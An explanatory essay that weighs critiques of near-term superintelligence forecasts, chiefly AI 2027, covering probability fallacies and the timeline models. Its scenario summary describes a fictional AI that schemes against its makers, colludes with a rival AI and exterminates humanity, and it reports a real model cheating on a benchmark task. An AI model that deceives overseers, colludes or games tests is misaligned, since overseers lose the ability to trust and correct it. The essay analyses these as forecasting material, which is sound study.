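# Is near-term superintelligence science or fiction? The critics of short AI timelines and the case for decades of preparation

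## What do short-timeline forecasts say, and what does it mean to call them fiction?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. People with short timelines expect AI that outdoes the best humans at nearly every mental task within a few years. People with long timelines expect it to take decades, and some doubt it will come at all. The argument sharpened when *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story of a company that builds such a system before the end of 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the same year, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, that it was "a work of fiction, not a work of science".

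Governments have a few years to prepare, perhaps less, if the forecasters are right, and may have decades if the critics are. The dispute mixes three separate questions: whether the forecast is well made, whether its date is right, and what people should do while nobody knows the date. The first two are separate because a careful forecast can still get the date wrong and a careless one can get it right by chance.

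### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most mental work. Definitions vary, so two people who give different dates may mean different things. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company announces AGI in July 2027, when it releases a cheap model that outperforms its typical employee. Superintelligence is a much higher bar. The scenario's web edition defines it as a system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task".

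A third term, the time horizon, comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The scenario cites METR's finding that the horizon on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the first rate and eightfold at the second. The scenario projects that, if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human years.

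Recursive self-improvement drives the story. An AI company uses its AI to do AI research, the research produces a better AI, and the better AI does the next round of research faster. If this loop makes progress accelerate sharply, the result is called an intelligence explosion. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments need computing power ("compute"), which better software cannot create.

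*AI 2027* measures the strength of the loop with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better training methods. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in compute, so at a multiplier of 10, with compute growing at its normal rate, total progress runs about five times as fast. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human researchers. If the cost of training a given model halves every year under human researchers, and AI multiplies their speed by 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human science would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, the AI hits the same limits after 18 to 37 days, and progress levels off.

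### What happens in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a similar, rougher scenario in 2021 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in a livelier style, working as a part-time volunteer according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The thriller prose and the forecasting therefore came largely from different people, which matters when critics call the scenario fiction.

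The team started from the present, wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over several times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They warned readers that "much of this is guesswork".

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. Each of its systems helps build the next.

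| System | Date in the story | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Solves well-specified coding problems fast but fails at even simple long tasks; the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Comes close to the best human research engineers and keeps learning every day; multiplier of 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Does the work of the best human coders, faster and more cheaply; multiplier of 4, rising to 10 by June |
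| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Outdoes every human at AI research; multiplier of about 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027, in one ending only | Far exceeds the best human AI researchers, and by mid-2028 exceeds top human geniuses in every field |

Even within the story, the loop has limits. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster because coding is not the only bottleneck. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and after that the US and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other the lead.

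The plot is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Agent-4's training has rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and the system ends up working against the company that built it. Researchers find circumstantial evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo in October 2027. The story then splits according to whether a joint committee of company and government representatives decides to keep using Agent-4.

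In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 wins the trust of the US government, then strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese AI counterpart, and in 2029 a joint successor replaces both. In mid-2030 that successor kills almost all humans with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. By February 2028 a descendant, Safer-3, outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. AI Futures Project wrote this ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, but added that it was not a recommendation.

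Several research appendices support the story. The one on dates, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, which is a narrower target than superintelligence. Such a system could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters used two methods. One extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the level they think a superhuman coder needs. The other starts from the date when they expect AI to max out RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and then adds time for the gaps between that test and real work.

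The results were much less dramatic than the story. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that took part, reported them in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. Using the second method, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028, another forecaster's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After each allowed for factors outside the model, the medians moved to 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch considered government intervention, a war over Taiwan, and the chance that AI companies would have setbacks or put their effort elsewhere. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

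Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that they set the story in 2027 because it shows "something like our mode", the single most likely date. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. A superhuman coder could not arrive before 2025 but could easily arrive decades after the most likely date, which makes the median later than the mode. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He also said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one forces its authors to commit themselves. It would be understandable but wrong to read the title as the authors' median, and in November 2025 they put a note near the top of the page to prevent that mistake.

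### Four charges in one word

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski used the word before Marcus did, in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his site Idle Words. The talk argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. Ceglowski called the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", then went through the premises that Bostrom's argument needs. In September 2026, several employees of the AI company Anthropic announced online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport then went further than Ceglowski in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to build such a machine, or even whether one is possible.

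These critics use the word "fiction" for at least four different complaints. One is that the forecasts offer a story instead of an estimate. Another is that the numbers lack support. A third is that nobody has described a mechanism that would produce the predicted events. The last is that superintelligence is impossible, or too poorly defined to forecast.

Marcus presses the complaint about storytelling hardest. He argues that AI 2027 uses narrative technique where it should use forecasting. For example, when the reader most needs to know how Agent-3 works, the scene shifts to the president receiving a briefing about it. He also objects that AI 2027 describes no other scenarios and gives no odds for them. He overstates this a little, since there are two endings and the appendix contains full probability ranges for one milestone. But AI 2027 gives no probability for the whole path, from the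 theft of Agent-2 to the committee's vote, and until December 2025 there was no note beside the story itself giving Lifland's considered median for the coder, which is 2030.

His verdict on the numbers is mixed, which people miss when they quote only the line about fiction. He finds the opening claim, that superhuman AI will outdo the Industrial Revolution within a decade, "simply asserted", without reference to productivity studies. He thinks the authors read METR's graph far too charitably. Yet he calls the appendix on coding thoughtful and says it makes a decent case that superhuman coding *might* come by 2027. He correctly points out that only one of the three forecasts reached even odds by that year, and after the adjustments none did. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* answers the complaint about straight lines on graphs by saying that a forecast should start with a straight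 line.

The authors call their account up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows, because after that the story depends mainly on AI's effect on AI research rather than on measured trends. In the story, it takes a year to get from a system that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything. They thought this could plausibly go five times slower or faster, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

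As for mechanism, Marcus asks whether the authors explain how anyone would build these systems and answers flatly that they do not. Agent-2, he writes, "basically just happens, by magic". That is too strong. The web edition explains two techniques behind Agent-3 at some length. Today's language models reason by writing out text and reading it back, and each token (a word or piece of a word) carries only about 16.6 bits of information if the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000. "Neuralese" would let a model pass its internal state, thousands of numbers at a time, straight back to itself, which might carry over a thousand times as much. The other technique, iterated distillation and amplification, works in two steps:

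1. Give a model far more time, or many copies of itself, so that it produces better answers than it could alone.
2. Train a new model to reach those answers directly, then repeat with the new model.

The authors lack evidence that either technique will deliver on schedule. They concede that, to their knowledge, no leading company had put neuralese into its best models, and they guess that the gains were too small to justify the cost. The second technique had worked mainly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The story depends on it also working for research judgement, which no program can check, and assumes that by early 2027 the models have become good judges of such work themselves. Marcus attacks this assumption with his best example. A company can generate maths problems and verify every one, but nobody knows how to generate verified data about what would happen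 if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. The story does propose a mechanism, then, but it remains unclear whether gains from training on checkable tasks can spread to uncheckable ones.

Newport writes that we do not know whether superintelligent machines are possible, and he dismisses self-improving AI as a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. Marcus does not raise this doubt. He thinks parts of the scenario, such as AI escaping human control altogether, might never happen, but that people will probably need to prepare for general intelligence.

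Any of the four charges can hold without the others. A forecast's numbers may be sound or invented whether it is written as a vivid story or a plain table of dates. Someone can extend METR's trend without a theory of which technique will keep it going, and someone with a complete theory may still have no idea of the date. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, a superhuman coder could still arrive in 2027. Only the charge of impossibility, if true, would settle when superintelligence will come. The other three are reasons to trust a forecast less, but not to believe the opposite.

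### What Marcus claims about time

Marcus's claim about dates is narrower than his tone suggests. He writes that the scenario "almost certainly" underestimates the time left to prepare for general intelligence, "by years if not decades". This claim is about general intelligence, not superintelligence, and he is nearly certain only that the error is at least years. He raises decades as a possibility without committing to it. The scenario dates AGI to July 2027, so AGI in 2030 would be late enough to confirm his claim.

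Later in the same essay, he says he highly doubts AGI will come within three years but cannot "absolutely promise" that it will not come within ten, which from 2025 means by 2035. His most dismissive figure, a probability near zero, is for the whole dark story, in which humanity is gone and domesticated replacements have taken its place by 2035, and not for AGI alone. He gets it by multiplying the odds of eight separate steps.

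The authors' own numbers are closer to this view than the dispute suggests. In April 2025, Lifland's considered median for a superhuman coder was three years later than the date in the story. People on both sides would have bet against 2027. They disagreed about how much probability to give the early years and whether superhuman coding would quickly lead to everything else. The authors' dates have since moved. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

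"Not 2027", "not for decades" and "never" are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence. A missing step in the 2027 scenario is enough to make "not 2027" likely. "Not for decades" requires a reason to think that the obstacles will last twenty years or more, despite changes in method that nobody can foresee. "Never" requires an argument that no machine could be superintelligent, and Newport, who comes closest to making one, says only that we do not know and that many key innovations are missing.

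Marcus expects a longer timeline but still wants preparation to start now. He shares the forecasters' worry that society is unprepared, complains that the United States had passed almost no legislation on AI risks, and expects bad actors to misuse more capable systems even if no machine ever goes rogue. He wants an international research effort on safer kinds of AI, which would take years to build, and writes that if we don't start now, we won't be ready in ten years either.

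## Does a detailed story count as evidence?

When Marcus calls *AI 2027* fiction, he has in mind an old psychology experiment about a woman named Linda. The scenario reminds him a little of the experiment because people love vivid scenarios but are bad at judging how probable they are. He gives the comparison only one sentence, but the experiment helps explain why a detailed forecast can feel more likely than a vague one even though it must be less likely.

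### What detail does to a reader

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. This mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, is an error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and the chance that two things are both true cannot exceed the chance that either one is true.

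Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They asked a new group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When they changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% made the mistake. When they offered a $10 bet instead of asking about probability, 56% picked the worse bet. Statistical training helped only when the comparison was easy to see. On the rating scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got it wrong, but 85% of doctoral students in decision science did when the two statements were in a list of eight.

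Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer an easier question, which is how well the description fits Linda. She sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the fit even though it excludes bank tellers who aren't feminists. Almost everyone ranked the statements correctly when the sketch was removed and Linda was described only as a 31-year-old woman.

A plausible cause can make a story about the future seem more likely, just as a good fit can. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended that year. The average estimates were 0.14%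 for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. (These are geometric means, which a few very high guesses cannot dominate.) The experts therefore rated the longer story more than three times as likely as the suspension it included. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people first judge how likely a suspension would be *if* Russia invaded, which is fairly likely, and then give too high an estimate for the two events together because they start from that figure.

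*AI 2027* contains many causal links. For example, China steals Agent-2, which shrinks the American lead, which makes the committee afraid to slow down. These links make each event easier to believe, even though adding events can only lower the probability of the whole story.

A reader can still learn something about probability from a scenario. Tversky and Kahneman also asked students about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. One group gave an average estimate of 2.2% for any such flood, while another gave 3.1% for one caused by a Californian earthquake. Some students in the first group had presumably not thought of earthquakes. A reminder would have given them good reason to raise their estimate for floods in general, but not to rate the earthquake flood as more likely than a flood from any cause. Similarly, someone who had never considered that an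 AI company might use its AI for AI research has reason to think superintelligence somewhat more likely after learning of that route. That doesn't give them a reason to expect the theft, the whistleblower or the 6–4 vote.

The experiment also concerns readers, not forecasters. It gives them reason to distrust the confidence they feel after finishing *AI 2027*, but a forecast can be right even if people believe it for bad reasons.

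### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus tries to show how unlikely the story is by multiplying probabilities. He imagines eight conditions that must all hold, gives each a 5% chance, and assumes for simplicity that they are independent, meaning that whether one holds does not change the probability of the others. The result is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He calls 5% generous, "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", and concludes that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

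He never lists the eight. His examples include reliable AI agents, new techniques such as neuralese, a very specific set of political choices, particular motives in the machines, humans who go down without a fight, and car factories that convert easily to making robots. He also gives no reason for 5%, and the answer depends almost entirely on that number and on independence:

| Assumption about the eight steps | Chance that all eight happen |
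|---|---|
| 5% each, independent | About 4 in 100 billion |
| 47.5% each, independent | 0.26% |
| 80% each, given that the earlier steps happened | 17% |
| Even odds between a world where each step has a 90% chance and a world where each has 5% | 21.5% |

Part of his point holds in every row. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole story has only about a 17% chance of coming true. For the whole story to reach even odds, each step would need a chance of about 92%. So a reader who finds every page of *AI 2027* plausible should still expect the story as a whole to be wrong. But 17%, about the chance of rolling a six, is not indistinguishable from zero.

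The last row shows how wrong the estimate can be if we treat the steps as independent when they are not. Suppose that AI research is either easy or hard to automate. If it is easy, reliable agents arrive early, new techniques follow quickly and governments panic when the story predicts, so each step has a 90% chance. If it is hard, everything stalls and each step has a 5% chance. Nobody knows which is true, so we give each possibility even odds. The average chance of a single step is then 47.5%, and raising that to the eighth power gives 0.26% for all eight steps. The correct figure is half of 0.9⁸ plus half of 0.05⁸, or about 21.5%, which is more than eighty times as high.

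The gap arises because each success is evidence about which world we are in. The first step has a 47.5% chance. If it succeeds, we are probably in the easy world, and the chance of the second step rises to about 86%. If that succeeds too, the third has about a 90% chance. Someone who multiplies by 47.5% at every step ignores the evidence from the earlier successes.

Marcus doesn't really believe the steps are independent either. In the same essay he argues that the scenario's errors accumulate, and that if AI systems that are great at research don't arrive by the end of 2025, everything after them moves back. That is a good argument, but by the same logic an early first step makes the later ones more likely to be on time.

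The 5% figure also doesn't match what the forecasters themselves believed about the steps. They had to choose specific goals for their rogue AI, and Lifland told AXRP that he thought they had given that choice perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. If that 50% limit holds for the goals they chose, these two steps alone bring the dark ending down to 10% at most, before counting the theft or the votes. These numbers are guesses, but they show that the team did not think its own ending probable in detail, and that getting to 4 in 100 billion takes much lower guesses than theirs.

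### The multiple stage fallacy

Some people think that Marcus's whole method is a mistake. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article that quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the race into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures would have left him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver's low starting number may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. His more likely error was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have a 50% chance at each remaining one.

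Yudkowsky identifies three ways to go wrong. First, people forget to ask how likely a step is given that all the earlier ones happened, and even when they remember, they find it hard to change their minds as much for an imagined surprise as they would for a real one. Second, they treat one route as the only route. Third, they avoid very high probabilities because those sound overconfident, so anyone can push the total towards zero by adding more stages. He concludes that nobody should use the method. The article adds that this kind of argument may sound more convincing to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy, because learning about Linda makes them ready to believe that long chains are hopeless.

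The blogger jefftk (2016), whom Yudkowsky had accused of the same error, defended multiplying probabilities in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He had used the method to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work, and had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the cryonics company are clearly related, so he estimated the chance that the company would fail even if society survived. He could see only one serious route from freezing to revival, so he had not left out alternatives. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. He agreed that it is hard to imagine surprises properly and took this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

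jefftk also points out that two bad examples cannot show that a method usually fails. Businesses use it all the time to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, and he thinks they do much better than they would by guessing the total. Breaking a plan into steps also makes people notice what could go wrong. The comparison with business has a limit, because a company can watch thousands of customers pass or fail each step, and nobody has watched thousands of civilisations try to build superintelligence.

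The formula is not in dispute. P(A and B and C) equals P(A), times P(B given A), times P(C given A and B). But people can put the wrong numbers into it. Marcus assumes the events are independent, which is the first error Yudkowsky lists. He also picks a very low probability without support, which shrinks the product faster than a series of middling probabilities would.

### One story or many

Most people want to know how likely superintelligence is by a given year, but even a correct figure for the whole chain would give only the probability of that one story. Many other stories could lead to superintelligence. China might steal nothing, the breakthrough might come from a different technique, or the whole sequence might run two years late. If 200 different stories each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, and no two could both happen, the chance that one of them came true would be 20%.

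Adding up routes can also mislead. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, TFD, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes can make almost anything look likely. If the 200 stories each got 3 in 1,000 instead of 1, the total would be 60%. TFD notes that people rarely write out such a sum and instead just say that there are many ways for something to happen, leaving the large number to the reader's imagination.

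We can avoid both errors by asking which steps every route shares. Superintelligence could arrive without a theft or a whistleblower, so doubts about those events should hardly change our estimate of when it will arrive. If every route needs AI agents that can work reliably for long periods, doubts about reliability apply to all of them. Marcus's objections about reliability therefore matter much more to that estimate than his objections about politics or robot factories.

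### Why forecasters write stories anyway

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but they warned against using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities. AI Futures Project claims some of the same benefits but also has a more ambitious goal, predictive accuracy. It admits that the task is impossible to do well and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go, but points out that the US military still finds it useful to game out a conflict over Taiwan.

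Writing out events in order exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. Lifland said that the team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months. They could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic and allowed enough time, so the published slowdown ending depends on luck. Their failure reflects their view of the world, though a team with different assumptions might have succeeded.

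A detailed story also has to explain how its events fit together, which the bare claim that "AI takes over" does not. In *AI 2027*, the AI has effectively won by the end of 2027, yet humans survive until 2030. When the interviewer asked why the AI waits, Lifland answered that it first needs enough robots, factories and power plants to manage without people. That explanation may be wrong, but it is specific enough for readers to dispute.

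A consistent story can include steps that aren't the most likely ones. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chose the most likely event would never include anything strange, yet the chance of at least one strange event over two years is about 52%. He thinks the team probably included too few strange events, though he concedes that adding more would have given critics more to attack.

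The authors also wanted to be corrected, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Lifland was disappointed to see few good ones. Criticism of the forecasting models was more useful. The pseudonymous blogger titotal and a reader named Peter Johnson both found problems in the model used to forecast dates, and the team changed it.

Lifland is open about a less scientific purpose for writing a scenario. He said it feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to finish it. Tversky and Kahneman warned about this effect, in which the same vividness that helps a reader think through a possibility also makes it seem more probable.

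The story and its appendices are not independent pieces of evidence. The team finished much of the work on computing power early and put the figures into the story. Late in the project, it wrote the forecasts of dates and of the speed of later progress, mostly explaining reasoning it already had. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little.

### A sceptic's story

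titotal has written a story too, "Slopworld 2035", in which AI destroys civilisation without ever becoming very clever. A company called Vastum replaces its architects with a chatbot. The chatbot only fills in a form for an ordinary computer program, and underpaid workers in India secretly step in when customers get annoyed. One developer ends up with an apartment block that has no boiler room. Investors keep paying, other industries copy the idea, and experts lose their jobs to systems that cannot do them. Eventually an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

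The missing boiler room makes titotal's story convincing, just as the committee vote does in *AI 2027*. Multiplying probabilities, as Marcus does, would also put the story's likelihood near zero, since it needs years of hype, captured media, weak regulation and a reckless military all at once. But titotal says that the story is not a forecast and probably won't happen, and he separates it from a sourced list of present-day problems and a discussion of how likely it is. He warns readers that fiction encourages them to suspend disbelief, and that an author has to pick one outcome even when unsure.

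Still, titotal claims that his disaster has some advantages over the usual ones, because it needs far less capable AI and could happen even if the AI had good intentions. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't give a probability for either story. The main difference is that titotal offers his story as an illustration of a danger, while the *AI 2027* team offers its story as its best guess about the future and so should give readers more numbers.

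### Which literary devices matter

The novelist Ewan Morrison helped Marcus identify the techniques that make *AI 2027* persuasive. Several of them, including the troubled president, the thriller pacing and the handsome website, could be removed without changing any of its claims. The statement of credentials is a little different, because expertise is some reason to listen, and Marcus gives the authors credit for theirs.

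The graphs matter more, because a careless reader could mistake their guesses for data. Marcus complains that they present largely fictional numbers in the style of science. A panel beside the story puts OpenBrain's revenue for 2026 at $35 billion and AI's share of US power capacity at 2.5%, in a format that a website might use for real statistics. But a precise guess is easier to check later than a sentence about rapid growth.

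When the story cuts from the laboratory to the White House, the reader may not notice if an explanation is missing. The notes supply some of what the story skips.

Marcus's most interesting example is the shift from neutral language to emotional, human language. Early on, AI 2027 puts an AI's "drives" in quotation marks. By September 2027, Agent-4 "likes succeeding at tasks" and schemes against its makers. This wording affects whether the forecast is true, because it implies a claim about what training does to a machine. AI 2027 admits the risk of treating the AI as human, but offers an argument. Training might first teach a model to gather information and resources as a way of being helpful. Working out the connection each time takes effort, so the model gradually stops doing it and pursues those things for their own sake. Marcus replies that companies have trained models to follow instructions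 for years without giving them drives in any deep sense. AI 2027 calls its account speculation, and Agent-4's behaviour cannot support it, because that behaviour was invented for the story.

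## Do the models behind the dates hold up?

The case for early dates therefore depends on the appendices to *AI 2027*, above all the one that predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. The computational physicist titotal, who also wrote "Slopworld 2035", worked through that appendix and its roughly 300 lines of code. In June 2025 he published a critique almost as long as the original.

### How the April 2025 model produced a date

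The AI Futures Project defined its target as a superhuman coder. A company has one once it can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers on 5% of its computing budget, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents only have to do the coding, so people may still choose the experiments.

For the method that extends METR's time-horizon trend (the trend method), Lifland used these inputs, with his 80% ranges in brackets:

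| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start, at 80% success | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | A judgement between measured trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months |
| Shape of the curve | 45% chance that doublings take equal time, 45% that each takes 10% less than the last, 10% that each takes 10% more | Mostly argument, plus a few recent data points |
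| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Guess |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Past falls in price, adjusted by judgement |
| Lead of companies' private models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Guess |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress once the coder exists | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | Guess |

The program forecasts a spread of dates by picking a random value from each uncertain input's range, calculating a date, and repeating this thousands of times.

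Only the starting horizon is a plain measurement. The horizon a superhuman coder needs matters a great deal, but it is a guess. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real work, then raised the figure to ten years to allow for the differences between that work and METR's tests. His co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put the figure at a month and a half. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, going from the bottom of Lifland's range to the top would take more than five years.

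Lifland gave more weight to the other approach, the gaps method, which starts from RE-Bench. A program scores the test's tasks, such as making code run faster. The forecasters counted the test as maxed out at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. The median human scored 0.66 in that time and the best AI about 0.6. They used five of the seven tasks and dropped one of the others because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

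They then listed what an AI that aced RE-Bench would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for handling several linked projects, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything missing from the list. These add up to about three and a half years, which the model shortens to account for AI speeding up the research along the way.

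Some of these estimates draw on a little data, but none is a measurement. For the feedback gap, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges with the help of a chatbot, got 0.8 to 45 months, and decided this seemed roughly right. FutureSearch's middle estimate for the same gap was 18 months, partly because an AI without automatic feedback would have to work out the unclear and changing wishes of dozens of people.

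Two careful groups can agree on the gaps method and still disagree widely about the date. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method and said it much preferred such forecasts to unaided intuition. It used the same range as Lifland for when AI would max out RE-Bench, but its median was four years later than his, largely because its gaps added up to about six years.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic objection to the list of gaps. It argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps whenever AI closes the known ones. A commenter replied that earlier tests had been much further from real AI research, but conceded that people had once expected a machine that mastered chess to have general intelligence. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for such unknown gaps, and FutureSearch allowed almost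 15.

### A curve that reaches infinity

titotal's main objection is to the shape of the curve. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 45% and a 40% chance to a "superexponential" curve, one that grows faster than that, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose an AI has a one-hour horizon and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

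4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never passes it. The AI gets through infinitely many doublings in under four years. The table compares this curve with constant doubling and with two other rates of shrinkage. It uses working time, so 2,000 hours is a year of one person's work.

| Horizon to reach | Constant doubling | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 15% shorter |
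|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month) | 33 months | 28 months | 24 months | 21 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 49 months | 39 months | 31 months | 25 months |
| 200,000 hours (a century) | 79 months | 54 months | 38 months | 28 months |
| Infinite | Never | 90 months | 45 months | 30 months |

If horizons double at a constant rate, requiring a century-long horizon for a superhuman coder instead of a year-long one delays its expected arrival by two and a half years. On the forecast's accelerating curve, the same change adds only seven months, and no horizon requirement, however long, can push the date past month 45. The date therefore depends largely on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on the horizon a coder needs, which Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about by a factor of 80.

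The starting point hardly matters either. The 45 months come from dividing the first doubling time by 10%, so the one-hour horizon doesn't affect them. A Reddit user tested this on the original program by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, making up that difference would take more than 13 years. But the most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, and the median was 2035. Measurements of how good AI is today therefore can't give the forecast much support.

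The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through titotal's critique in detail, agreed that this result was absurd, but thought it showed only that nobody should start the model so early. The reasons to expect acceleration apply only once an AI can take over tasks long enough to be worth delegating, and tasks that take nanoseconds are too short. Lifland made the same point in a May 2025 update to the model, and changed the program so that doubling times become more likely to shrink as the horizon grows. titotal found the curve with delayed acceleration even odder. Lifland replied that extending the horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than extending it from one day to ten, but that the case is less clear for shorter tasks.

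titotal was also astonished that the 10% was a fixed number. The authors gave no reason for choosing it, and every simulation used exactly that value. Lifland's update let it vary, but this moved the median by only one month in each method, since a rate that may be higher or lower than 10% can widen the range of dates without shifting the middle. Better treatment of diminishing returns, the tendency of research to get harder as it goes on, mattered much more. It added 13 months to the trend method and 8 to the gaps method.

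The forecast's best argument for expecting doubling times to shrink is that people who can keep a project going for a month already have most of the skills they need for a two-month project, whereas the step from one day to two is larger. titotal doubted this even for people, and doubted it more for language models, which learn from examples and have far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. Mowshowitz found the argument convincing for anyone past the basics. He thought someone who can sustain an effort for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year effort hard.

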